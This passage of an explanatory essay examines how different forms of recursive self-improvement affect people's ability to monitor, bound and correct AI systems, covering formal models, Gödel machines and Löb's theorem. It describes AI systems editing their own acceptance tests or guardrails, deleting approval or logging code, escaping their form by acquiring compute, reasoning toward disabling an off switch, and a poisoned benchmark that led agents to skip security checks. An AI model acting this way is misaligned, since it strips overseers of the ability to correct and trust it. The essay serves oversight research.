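# How the Form of Recursive Self-Improvement Affects Human Control of AI

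## What recursive self-improvement is and what overseeing it involves

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI improves AI, and the improved system, or its improved method of improvement, carries out the next round. Each round consists of finding a weakness, proposing a change, testing it and adopting it. A program might rewrite itself after proving that the rewrite helps, an agent might edit its own code, a model might train itself, or a laboratory run by AI might build the next model. People may find some of these forms much easier to watch and stop than others, which is the main reason to distinguish them. RSI was a theoretical idea for half a century, but *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes start-ups that now exist to pursue it and large AI companies that take it seriously.

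### From Good's machine to Yudkowsky's term

The best-known statement of the idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

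The argument has a gap. A machine that beats every human engineer can design something better than they can, but Good's definition does not settle whether it can design something better than itself.

In the fuller passage, which Vernor Vinge reprints in *Technological Singularity*, Good says the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is an odd safeguard because people learn to control the machine by asking it, so it has to be cooperative before they control it.

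Good (1962) noticed that a machine could improve in more than one way. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he imagined people teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He thought a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

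The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized the term "recursive self-improvement", which he used to mean an AI altering itself rather than building a replacement. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, gave the example of asking an AI to write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI stores its own memories with X, it can swap in the new algorithm, and this seemingly ordinary programming job then benefits all its later work, including its next improvement. Yudkowsky contrasted this with the common reply that humanity has been improving itself all along. People invented farming and used the surplus to feed more inventors, but their brains stayed roughly the same, whereas an AI that rewrites its source code changes the system that does the inventing.

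Yudkowsky added that the recursion has to keep going. A compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run) can optimise itself, run perhaps 50 per cent faster, and never improve again. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, improved itself for a few rounds and then stalled. Yudkowsky compared these cases to buying a single bond and spending the interest. A steady income $A$ gives total earnings of $A \cdot t$ after time $t$. If the investor reinvests everything, earnings grow in proportion to the accumulated total, which follows $e^{A t}$. He did not think that equations this simple could describe a real self-improving AI.

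Yudkowsky distinguished strong loops from weak ones with a thought experiment. Suppose that in 2008 someone had given engineers at the chip maker Intel computers from 2018, sealed so that nobody could learn from their design. He guessed that chip performance, then doubling about every eighteen months, would have doubled every seventeen instead. Intel's engineers use computers to design computers, which is a weak loop. If the engineers were themselves software running on Intel's chips, chips six doublings better would make them work 64 times as fast. The economist Robin Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had no clear line between a "tremendous" and a "fractional" influence. Hanson was right, and there is still no clear line between these degrees of recursion.

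Most people who now speak of RSI mean something broader than a program rewriting itself. For Conitzer, it means an AI system designing and creating a better AI system, which then does the same. The AI need not modify itself at all. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls the broad version "easy", since companies would only have to replace human researchers with AI ones. It calls the narrow version, in which a system changes its own design but keeps exactly the same memories and goals, "hard". The post concludes that a system that only modifies itself poses no danger of a successor with the wrong aims, because it creates no successor. But the goals stay the same only because the post defines "hard" that way, and a real self-edit might change them. One reader asked how creating "a new version of itself" differs from creating a successor, and it is hard to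 see a difference for purposes of oversight.

### What can change, and what changes it

A present-day AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. The scaffold is the ordinary code, prompts, memory and tools that turn the model into an agent able to run programs or open files. A successor is whatever a round of the self-improvement loop produces. It may be the same agent with one sentence of its prompt changed, or a new model with new weights.

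Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, give a formal account that covers both. They begin with ordinary machine learning, in which a system learns from experience. Experience never fixes what to do in every new case, because many ways of behaving fit the same data, so something has to guide the choice among them. The standard term for this is inductive bias, which in plainer words means the system's learning rules, such as which data it trains on, what objective it pursues and which optimiser adjusts its weights.

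So there are three components to track. The policy $h$ is how the system does its tasks: the model, or the model together with its prompts, memory and tools. The learning rules $B$ determine how the policy gets revised. The updater $U$ is the procedure that revises the learning rules. In one round of the loop, the policy changes first:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathcal{A}_{B_t}(h_t,\, E_{t+1})$$

The subscript $t$ counts completed rounds, including rounds in which no change is good enough to adopt. $E_{t+1}$ is new experience, which can be any data that helps the system learn. $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning process, which takes the old policy and the new experience and returns a new policy. The small $B_t$ attached to it means that it runs under the current learning rules. The equation also describes ordinary training.

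What makes the process recursive is in the other equation:

$$(B_{t+1},\, U_{t+1}) = U_t(B_t,\, h_{t+1},\, F_{t+1})$$

$F_{t+1}$ is feedback on how well the system performed and how earlier attempts at improvement went. The updater takes this feedback, the current learning rules and the new policy, and returns new learning rules and a new updater. $U$ appears on both sides of the equation because the updater can change itself.

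The subscripts also imply a delay. Suppose that in round 1 a system adopts a new policy, new learning rules and a new updater together. The new policy acts immediately. The new learning rules first shape a policy in round 2. The new updater first produces learning rules in round 2, and those rules shape a policy in round 3. A bad edit to the updater can therefore go unnoticed for two rounds, until it affects the system's work, unless someone tests the updater separately first.

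By this standard, much "self-improving" AI is not fully recursive. In conventional machine learning, a human designer chooses $B$. Meta-learning and AutoML, which search automatically for better ways to learn, revise parts of $B$ but by a fixed procedure. Promptbreeder evolves its task prompts together with the prompts that mutate them, but Pu and colleagues interpret its updater as fixed too. Full RSI requires that the updater change and that later rounds use the changed version. The LessWrong forum's entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* gives much the same condition, that the system must get better at making itself better.

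Pu and colleagues divide each round into four stages:

- In diagnosis, the system identifies a limitation in its behaviour or in how it learns.
- In proposal, it generates candidate changes, which have no effect yet.
- In evaluation, it checks the candidates against the acceptance criteria, and looks for tasks on which they make things worse. This check is the acceptance test.
- In adoption, it builds the accepted changes into the successor and keeps them for later rounds.

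The same stages apply whether the change is to $h$, to $B$ or to $U$.

### Three coding agents

An example from Pu and colleagues illustrates the difference. A coding agent keeps submitting patches (proposed fixes to a program) that it has not tested. Its experience consists of records of its past attempts and corrected solutions, and its feedback is whether the tests passed. People outside the loop have fixed the task, the acceptance criteria and the computing budget. Three versions of the agent each deal with the problem at a different level.

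One version edits its own prompt. It detects the untested patches, writes an instruction to run the tests before submitting, and tries the instruction on new coding tasks. If the results are good enough, the instruction stays in the prompt. The weights, the learning rules and the updater do not change. A reminder used for one submission and then dropped would not count, because nothing would carry over to the successor.

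Another version starts from the same diagnosis and edits the rule that selects its training data. Its updater counts failures and proposes a single new rule that increases the share of corrected examples of missed tests in the training set. A selection rule does nothing by itself, so the agent has to evaluate it indirectly, by running a trial training and testing the resulting policy. If the rule passes, it becomes part of $B$ and affects every later policy the system trains. Someone who reads the rule can see what data it favours, but it is much harder to tell how training on that data will change the weights.

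In the remaining version, the agent edits the procedure that changes such rules. Until now it has adjusted its selection rule directly from failure counts, and it proposes to search over several candidate rules instead. The agent has to run trial improvement rounds with the new procedure and test the resulting policies under the same outside criteria and the same total budget, because neither a test on coding tasks nor one training run can show whether this is a better way of making changes. If the search procedure passes, it becomes the new $U$ and determines which rules the agent considers from then on.

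Two of these edits may look identical, because a task prompt and a data-selection prompt are both a few lines of English in a file. Pu and colleagues classify them by what they do. An instruction to run tests belongs to $h$, while a rule for choosing training examples belongs to $B$. One shared prompt can do both jobs. To know how far an edit will reach, a reviewer has to find out what the system uses the text for.

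The example is also a favorable case for oversight, because none of the three versions can change the acceptance criteria. Real systems may not have this property.

### Monitoring, bounding and correcting

Oversight of such a loop is people's ability to monitor, bound and correct it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes control slightly differently, as the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI does, and treats recovery after a catastrophe separately. For a self-improving system, it makes sense to include correction in oversight, because a fault that nobody removes can pass to every later version.

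Monitoring a loop means seeing what changed and why. For the agent that edits its own prompt, a reviewer could compare the old and new prompts, look at the failed patches that led to the edit, and check the scores before and after. This is ordinary code review and takes minutes.

Bounding a loop means limiting what may change and how fast. An engineer could let the agent that edits its updater write to only one folder, store the acceptance test on a machine the agent cannot reach, cap its computing budget, and limit adopted changes to one a day. Bounding is attractive because the engineer doesn't need to understand the changes, though somebody still has to decide when to loosen the limits.

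Correcting a loop means stopping it, undoing what it did or redirecting it. Pu and colleagues report an experiment that shows why stopping may not be enough. The researchers Roesner and Kohno contaminated the benchmark that guided edits in Hyperagents, a system in which one agent edits its own improvement procedure and a second agent that does the tasks. Some of the benchmark's tasks used self-signed security certificates, which normal software rejects, and the editing agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. To fix this, someone would have had to find and delete the instruction, or restore a version from before the contamination.

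Corrigibility differs from oversight, although the two often appear together. It is a system's disposition to cooperate when someone with the authority to do so corrects it or shuts it down, rather than resist or manipulate them. Oversight concerns what people are able to do. Even a perfectly cooperative agent won't be corrected if nobody notices that it needs to be. An agent that deletes the line of code that makes it wait for approval is not corrigible, but a team with good backups may still be able to undo the damage. Under RSI, corrigibility also has to survive each round. Nothing in the two equations preserves it, because the loop optimizes for task performance. A successor will be as cooperative as its predecessor only if someone checks for that or builds it in.

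Human approval does not guarantee oversight, because people can keep approving steps after they have lost control of the process. Conitzer considers a case in which AI does all the work and people merely approve each step. He worries that at some point they will no longer understand what is going on and will let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple program in a setting they know well, people will probably find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI about its successor.

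### Whose self?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in the term is. He argues that where we draw a system's boundaries affects what we can understand about its abilities, and that self-improvement depends on how well a particular automated signal replaces human judgment on a particular task. He mainly disputes the expectation of explosive progress. He thinks a closed loop without varied inputs is more likely to degrade, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

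When a company's model helps to build the next one, employees choose the objective, the firm pays for the chips, contractors may supply some of the data, and a different model may grade the results. The old model goes out of use when the new one is ready. A process spread over people, firms and machines has improved, but nothing in it has improved itself in the way that Yudkowsky's memory-swapping program would. Calling that process a "self" wrongly suggests that it is a single agent.

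This seems correct about the broad sense of RSI, but it doesn't apply to the narrow sense, where one can at least identify the program that rewrote itself. The formal account can still be useful, because Pu and colleagues allow that human approval may remain part of the loop, and different components can fill the roles of $h$, $B$ and $U$. But the point does change what people need to oversee. Inspecting the model is not enough if the important change was to the data pipeline, the grading or the rules staff follow to approve a release. On the other hand, a process that involves many people can be stopped at more points. For example, a finance department can refuse to pay for the next training run without knowing how model weights work.

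It also makes it more useful to ask which steps still depend on a person than whether a process counts as RSI. At an October 2026 event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer took part in a working group on the conditions under which RSI should go ahead. The group's members soon found they had to be clearer about what they meant by RSI. Is it RSI if people still do some of the steps but AI greatly speeds up the whole process? Conitzer remarks that this already seems true today. Is it RSI if people only supply hardware?

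Anyone writing rules will face the same difficulty. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which setups call for stronger safeguards. A rule limited to programs that rewrite themselves would not cover the company in the example above, even if AI did nearly all of its research. A rule covering any use of AI in making AI would apply even to an engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a training script.

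## Why the form of self-improvement should affect oversight

According to the team behind the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, people broadly agree that systems capable of RSI need a new kind of oversight, but have no consensus on what it should look like. There is a simple argument that the answer will vary from loop to loop:

1. To monitor, bound and correct a loop, people need certain things from it, such as a change they can read or a test the system cannot rewrite.
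2. Forms of self-improvement differ in whether they provide these things.
3. Therefore people can oversee some forms better than others.

The argument is valid and few people would dispute its first premise, so its conclusion depends on the second. Some differences come with the form itself. For example, a loop that retrains a model changes the model's weights, which nobody can read. Other differences depend on how engineers set up the loop. File permissions determine whether an agent can edit its own tests, and the same agent could run with either setting. The "form" of a loop therefore has to include its permissions and the people involved in it, and a label like "self-editing agent" is too coarse. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly insist that any account of autonomous RSI specify how much people are involved and where.

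The conclusion only compares loops with each other, so the easiest one to oversee could still be too dangerous to run.

### Six properties

The first step in monitoring self-improvement is to read what changed. Prompts, tool definitions and the code that coordinates an agent's work are all text, which people can inspect and edit from outside, as Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. When the weights change, engineers can measure what the new model does, but they can't tell why by reading the weights. This opacity also makes it harder for an AI to improve itself. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen imagines a model that realises its working memory is too small for research. A program that understood its own workings could enlarge the memory directly, whereas an AI researcher looking at a black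 box may know about the weakness but not know how to fix it. A fully readable system would therefore be easier for people to check, but it could also improve itself more easily.

Limits on a self-improvement loop depend on who controls the acceptance test. If the system can edit the test or the files that hold its scores, it can pass without improving. Chen and colleagues describe research that applies this concern to safeguards in general. Inputs that influence an agent can also reach any control inside its runtime (the running program and the memory it uses), so an agent with enough access could modify its own guardrails. Pu and colleagues would let a system propose a new safeguard but not approve it alone. They would also keep final approval, top-level permissions and the power to restore old versions outside the system's control. They infer this rule from known cases of tampering and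 say it still needs to be tested.

A loop is also easier to bound if its updater cannot change. People can study a fixed updater over many rounds and set limits that suit it. An agent that always adds one sentence to its prompt is fairly predictable, even if nobody can predict the sentence. If the agent can also change how it produces edits, later edits may be of a kind nobody has seen.

How long a round of self-improvement takes affects all of oversight. A prompt edit can take effect within minutes, while a training run may last weeks, which gives people a chance to stop it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Technical primer* (2026), warns that faster AI research could outpace the work of measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Careful testing slows a loop down, but nothing forces a loop to include it. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications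 for AI Safety*, reports a chess programmer's estimate that it takes more than 10,000 games, about a day on a home computer, to confirm that a new version is 1 per cent better. Even that is optimistic, because a score of 5,050 to 4,950 is only one standard deviation from an even match. Reaching the usual 95 per cent confidence would take about 38,000 games if none were drawn.

Correcting a mistake may require undoing a change that successors have already inherited. Chen and colleagues observe that a mistake in a single answer disappears when the task ends and that engineers can roll back a bad weight update, but that a corrupted skill in a shared library spreads. A skill is a saved procedure, typically instructions with some code, that agents load when they need it. So a skill, which people can read, can be harder to reverse than a weight update, which they can't. Rolling back weights works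 only if somebody kept the old copy and later models have not learned from the bad model's output. In the Hyperagents experiment, successors inherited an instruction to skip security checks. Pu and colleagues report that the instruction disappeared in one run, when the system evolved on a benchmark that explicitly penalised the vulnerability, but this remedy requires people to know what to penalise.

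Finally, people can stop a loop more easily if it needs something they can withhold, most obviously computing power. Chen and colleagues note that a study of output refinement needs only paid access to a model, while a training loop needs specialised chips, and automated research at the frontier needs the resources of a large laboratory. People can therefore often stop the loops that are hard to interpret by withholding computing power. How well this would work is uncertain. Chen and colleagues discuss a study by Whitfill and Wu, who used data from four leading AI companies to estimate whether research labour can substitute for computing power. It can in their baseline model, but not in a version that accounts for the scale of the largest training runs. If labour can substitute, a cap on chips would slow a loop less than regulators might hope.

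### How published classifications order the forms

Researchers have classified self-improving systems in several ways, usually to map a field or estimate its potential. Turchin divides self-improvement into levels (hardware, learning, code and goal system), with around thirty sublevels, to estimate how powerful it could become. He argues that returns diminish at each level but that gains at different levels can multiply, so an AI could reach a mild form of superintelligence without any recursion. For instance, if thirty sublevels each gave a 10 per cent improvement, the total would be about seventeenfold ($1.1^{30} \approx 17$). Limiting one kind of change would therefore still let gains from all the others accumulate.

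Chen and colleagues classify self-improvement along two axes. The first is what improves: the system's behaviour in deployment, the model through training, the evaluator that defines "better", or the research process itself. The second is who validates the improvement. A person may review each change, an automatic signal may validate changes while people audit the results and control deployment, or the system may do everything without human review. Nearly all the work they surveyed keeps people in an auditing role. They think the stakes are highest where a system without human review also modifies its own evaluator, because no fixed standard then remains outside the loop. Their separate point about the shared skill library is that mistakes are worse when they last and spread.

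*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also uses two axes: what changes and where the feedback comes from. The things that can change include the environment, meaning the tasks and conditions in which an agent learns. Reviewers could easily overlook a change to the environment because it leaves the agent's own code untouched. The paper arranges the research into seven milestones, from refining a single output to full RSI, ordered by the scope of improvement and not by danger. It uses the term "improver" for everything that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies a change, including the acceptance test. For oversight it is better to keep the test separate, because a system that may revise how it searches for changes, but not the test those changes must pass, is much easier to bound than one that may revise both.

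The nine dimensions in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) come closer to the six properties. They include the target of an update, what produces it, how often updates happen and the criterion for accepting them, but not whether people can undo an update or withhold a resource. The omission makes sense because the classification is meant to help researchers invent new methods, and these questions matter mainly to someone who may want to stop the loop.

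*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) ranks forms of self-improvement by risk. It rates refining an answer as low risk, learning through memory as low to moderate, new skills as moderate, changes to prompts and planning as moderate to high, changes to weights as high, and meta-improvement, in which a system changes how it improves itself, as high to very high. Yang gives no argument for these ratings. The lowest and highest look right, but those in between are doubtful. New skills rank below changes to weights, although by Chen and colleagues' reasoning a corrupted skill in a shared library can be harder to remove than a bad weight update. The ranking also doesn't account for who controls the test used to judge a change. Retraining a model under an outside test, with the old weights saved, may be safer than letting an agent edit its prompt and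 grade itself.

A better basis for a ranking is how far the effects of a change reach, which *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems for scientific discovery, calls its radius. A script for one task affects one branch of the research. A new rule for when to use a skill can affect many tasks, and a change to the evaluator or to permissions can reshape the whole system. According to the paper, reach matters because the further a change reaches, the less people learn by testing the changed part alone. A stricter verifier might work perfectly by itself and still suppress useful exploration in the full system. Reach and persistence together would justify putting meta-improvement at the top, as Yang does, because a changed updater affects every later update.

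### Why a changed updater undermines earlier checks

Suppose reviewers have examined 300 updates from one updater and found nothing harmful. If those updates are a fair sample of what the updater produces, the reviewers can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 in 100 of its updates is harmful. If the updater then changes, that estimate no longer applies, because the 300 updates came from the old version.

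Changing either the policy or the updater makes old test results out of date. Reviewers can immediately rerun the same tests on a new policy, but a new updater needs trial rounds. If the updater changes every ten rounds, reviewers never have more than ten rounds of evidence about the current version.

Pu and colleagues describe a fair test of a new updater. Researchers would start two copies of a system from the same inherited state, one with the old updater and the other with the new one. Both would get the same tasks, budget and outside acceptance tests. The researchers would then compare the updates each copy produced and check whether people could still understand and reverse them. This is expensive, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to check only whether performance went up.

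A revised updater can also weaken the checks on it. Pu and colleagues distinguish the modification boundary, which specifies the components that may change, from the control boundary, which determines who may propose, approve, carry out, interrupt or revoke a change. To save time, an updater might start to log only the changes it classes as major. Reviewers would then approve changes using a less complete record, even though the approval rules had stayed the same. Pu and colleagues therefore want people to retest what the logs cover whenever the logging changes.

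There is little direct evidence of this danger so far. In the Hyperagents experiment, the documented change was to the instructions of the agent that does the tasks, and Pu and colleagues note that this does not show a change to the updater. They also found that studies of revised improvement procedures focus more on capability gains than on whether people can still intervene. The case for treating the updater specially therefore rests mostly on reasoning, but that reasoning is hard to reject because it does not depend on the system being hostile or even especially capable.

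### The properties applied to two loops

The earlier coding agent edits only its own prompt, and its acceptance test is on a separate machine. In an automated laboratory, by contrast, AI would choose the data, run the training and revise its own research methods to produce the next model. Chen and colleagues describe a small precedent for such a laboratory, a system called A-Evolve-Training that ran the post-training (the stage after a model's initial training) of a 30-billion-parameter model. It completed four rounds over several weeks with no person in the loop, although people had set the objective and the range of options.

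| Property | Prompt-editing agent | Automated laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Can people read the changed part? | Yes, it is a few lines of text | They can read code and data rules, but not weights |
| Is the acceptance test out of reach? | Yes, by design | Doubtful if AI also writes and runs the evaluations |
| Can the updater change? | No | Yes, whenever research methods change |
| How long does a round take? | Minutes | Days to months |
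| Can people undo a change? | Yes, unless other agents have copied it | Yes, if they kept the old weights and no later model has learned from the new one |
| Does the loop need something people can withhold? | Access to a model, which a provider can cut off unless the weights are downloadable | Large amounts of computing power |

The agent is easier to read, test and predict, while the laboratory is slower and easier to deprive of resources, so neither is easier to control in every respect. The comparison suggests that a team running the agent should limit how many edits it can adopt in a day and stop other agents from copying them automatically. For the laboratory, controlling the chips and requiring a pause between training runs would probably achieve more than additional code review.

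The answers also depend on details that can change quickly. If someone gives the agent write access to its test, most of its advantage is lost. In the laboratory, much depends on what people still do. AISI says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, but that as AI does more of the work, each generation of AI has more influence on the next.

A-Evolve-Training also shows that a change to the updater can be an improvement. Partway through the run, the system detected that its development score was rising without a matching gain on the outside target. It then revised its search policy to treat a misleadingly high score as evidence against a candidate. Most supervisors would have welcomed this change, but it would still have made what they had learned about the old search policy less useful.

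### Three objections

Real systems mix these forms. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a system which improves its outputs, then its evaluator and then its research method would occupy three cells of their grid, and that the grid cannot show that it is one system. The best way to handle this is to apply the six properties to each route by which a system can change. For example, an agent might edit its prompt and also choose data for its own retraining. People can read the prompt edits, but this gives them no assurance about the new weights. People can oversee a mixed system no better than they can oversee its hardest route to oversee, and they may do worse because changes interact. Pu and colleagues note that scanning individual skill packages does not establish that they are safe in combination. Mixing therefore makes the assessment longer and the result less reassuring, but the routes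 still differ on the six properties.

A harder objection to answer is that an edit can be readable without being understood. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each edit can check 48 in an eight-hour day, and a fast agent could produce that many in an hour. Text can also mislead. Chen and colleagues mention SkillMutator, a benchmark of attacks in which a skill's plain-language description does not match what its code does. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that drift in a skill library can change an agent's behaviour while the underlying model stays the same, so the problem may not lie in any single edit.

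Still, people can check text without reading every line. They can search it, compare versions automatically, check a random sample, and trace an incident back to the edit responsible. They can do much less of this with weights. Designers can also keep the editable part small. Chen and colleagues describe SHARP, a system for financial trading agents, which confines changes to a structured set of rules that people can audit, compare version by version and roll back. This makes the system somewhat less flexible, but a person can check its changes. But the objection is right that readability helps much less in a fast loop, where the system may make changes faster than people can understand them.

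The remaining objection is that a capable system may not stay in the form its designers chose. An agent with permission to edit only its prompt, but with internet access and a payment card, could rent computers and retrain a copy of a downloadable model. Its supervisors would then be checking prompt edits while the improvement happened through retraining. People might also change the form themselves. Conitzer analyses the decision to start RSI as a game in which another party faces the same choice, and a company that fears a rival has a reason to replace a slow, readable self-improvement loop with a faster one.

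The best reply is that a loop can change form only if it gains something it did not have before, such as write access, login credentials, money or chips, and people can guard these from outside. Yang proposes putting them under a separate administrative identity, with short-lived credentials for narrow purposes, caps on computing and spending, and a shutdown mechanism the agent cannot modify. The agent can request more authority but can't grant it to itself. If the controls work, an attempt to change form shows up as a request or a blocked action, which gives people a chance to intervene. Yang's paper reports no implementation of this design. If a system can break through such controls, or a company decides to lift them, the loop's original form offers no protection.

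## Systems that must prove a change is good before making it

The Gödel machine is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the code that tests and applies rewrites, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines* (2003), named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formal statements that refer to themselves. The design is theoretical. Systems that approximate it, such as the coding agents in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues), test their changes instead of proving them useful.

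### From axioms to new code

One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that needs at least a litre of petrol an hour, has to find hidden depots in partly unknown surroundings, and earns reward in proportion to how long it lasts. Its designers give it an ordinary control program, which may be poor, and a second program that searches for proofs. They also write down axioms that describe:

- how each instruction changes the contents of the machine's memory
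- the code and data the machine starts with
- what its actions cost and which inputs count as reward
- whatever the designers know about the surroundings
- the standard rules of arithmetic and probability
- the goal, as a utility function

A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

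Here $s$ is the complete state of the machine, $Env$ is the state of its surroundings, $t$ is the present, $T$ is the end of the machine's life and $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$. $E_\mu$ is the average over the surroundings' possible responses, weighted by a probability distribution $\mu$. Searching for proofs takes time the robot could have used to find petrol, so $u$ takes that lost time into account.

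The proof searcher runs short programs, called proof techniques, that produce proofs, rather than trying every possible proof in order of length. Each technique gets a share of the running time equal to its prior probability, and the total time doubles in each phase. If a technique with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 would find the proof, the search takes at most a few thousand times as long as running that technique alone. A technique can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what is currently in memory, so it cannot add an invalid step.

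Alongside each proof, the searcher builds a candidate program, *switchprog*, that would carry out the rewrite. It is looking for a proof of one particular statement:

$$u(\text{run } switchprog \text{ at } t_1) > u(\text{keep the current code at } t_1)$$

The time $t_1$ is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. Once the machine has the proof, it waits until $t_1$ and then hands control to *switchprog*, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

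Schmidhuber calls such a switch globally optimal. Keeping the current code means continuing to search, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that switching now is better than continuing to search, though the new code may not be the best possible. The result is relative to the axioms, the utility function and the original searcher. The machine will not make any improvement it cannot prove, however large. Gödel showed that any consistent system of this strength leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also lack the time and memory to find some proofs that do exist.

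### What an overseer gets from the proof

Every switch the original searcher makes comes with a proof that anyone with the axioms and a proof checker can verify, without trusting whatever found it. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) likewise argues that it doesn't matter if language models hallucinate, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. A proof also covers every case the axioms allow, not just the tasks somebody thought to include in a test.

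This advantage may not last beyond the first rewrite, because nothing requires the new code to keep proving that its changes are good. Schmidhuber replies that the machine makes its first change only if that change is useful given all the later changes it leads to, and he expects that in many cases the machine will speed up its proof search rather than abandon it. This condition protects the machine's utility, but it doesn't guarantee that the overseer will keep receiving proofs. If skipping the proofs would earn more reward, the machine would have a valid proof that it should skip them.

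The utility function can also give no value to things that overseers need. Schmidhuber allows a looser rule under which the machine makes a change as soon as it can prove that the change does not lower its utility. A rewrite that deletes the activity logs could pass if the logs have no effect on reward. An off switch has negative value, because the utility function accounts for the possibility that the machine can extend its own life. If the axioms describe the switch, the machine might be able to prove that disabling it is useful.

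Engineers could fix part of this by keeping the checker on separate hardware and requiring a proof for every later change. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem would then no longer apply, because it requires all the software to be modifiable. He criticises earlier designs because their hard-wired proof searchers could slow them down by a factor of far more than $10^{1000}$. A fixed checker would slow the machine much less than a fixed searcher, though, because checking a proof is quick and the machine could still rewrite its search to make it faster.

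### Why a system cannot fully trust its own proofs

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system $T$, and write $\Box P$ for "$T$ can prove $P$". To trust its own reasoning in general, the agent would have to accept that whatever $T$ proves is true, which means accepting $\Box P \to P$ for every statement $P$. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out for any consistent $T$ that includes ordinary arithmetic, because such a system can prove $\Box P \to P$ only if it can already prove $P$.

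The derivation uses a self-referential sentence $L$, built so that $T$ proves $L$ equivalent to $\Box L \to P$ ("if this sentence is provable, then $P$"). Assume that $T$ proves $\Box P \to P$. Then $T$ also proves each of these lines:

1. $\Box L \to \Box(\Box L \to P)$, because $T$ can prove that $L$ implies $\Box L \to P$.
2. $\Box L \to (\Box\Box L \to \Box P)$, because if an implication and its first half are both provable, so is its second half.
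3. $\Box L \to \Box\Box L$, because $T$ can check a proof and so prove that the proof exists.
4. $\Box L \to \Box P$, from lines 2 and 3.
5. $\Box L \to P$, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. $L$, because line 5 is equivalent to it.
7. $\Box L$, because lines 1 to 6 amount to a proof of $L$.
8. $P$, from lines 5 and 7.

The argument works for any $P$. If $T$ trusted itself about every statement, it could prove that $0 = 1$.

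Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) showed why this matters for self-improvement in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They studied agents that approve successors much like themselves, which approve similar successors in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose an agent performs an action $b$ only if it can prove in $T$ that $b$ achieves its goal $G$, and it is considering building a faster successor that follows the same rule. The agent cannot tell which actions the successor will choose, but it knows that the successor will have a proof of $b \to G$ for each one. To approve the successor, it has to get from $\Box(b \to G)$ to $b \to G$. By Löb's theorem, $T$ allows this step only for actions that $T$ can already prove to work, so the agent would have to check the successor's possible actions one by one.

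In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) start from the Vingean principle, named after Vernor Vinge, that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. An agent building a smarter successor therefore has to reason about it in general terms, which they call Vingean reflection. They argue that standard expected utility theory is a poor model of this reasoning and that formal proof is the best model available, though they doubt that real agents would rely on proof alone.

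The Gödel machine has the same difficulty. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But finding proofs sooner is useful mainly because of the rewrites they justify. To show that those future rewrites will help, the machine has to infer that what it can prove is true. Löb's theorem suggests that fewer rewrites will pass the test than one might expect, especially changes to the machine's own reasoning. This doesn't refute the optimality theorem, which concerns only rewrites that have passed.

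### Ways round the problem and what they cost

The simplest workaround is to give each successor a weaker formal system. If $T_2$ consists of $T_1$ plus the axiom that everything $T_1$ proves is true, an agent using $T_2$ can approve a successor using $T_1$. Starting from an agent that uses $T_{100}$, this allows a hundred generations of successors before the process has to stop. That limit would be unacceptable to a designer who wants endless improvement, but it might be useful to someone who wants to restrict the number of rounds.

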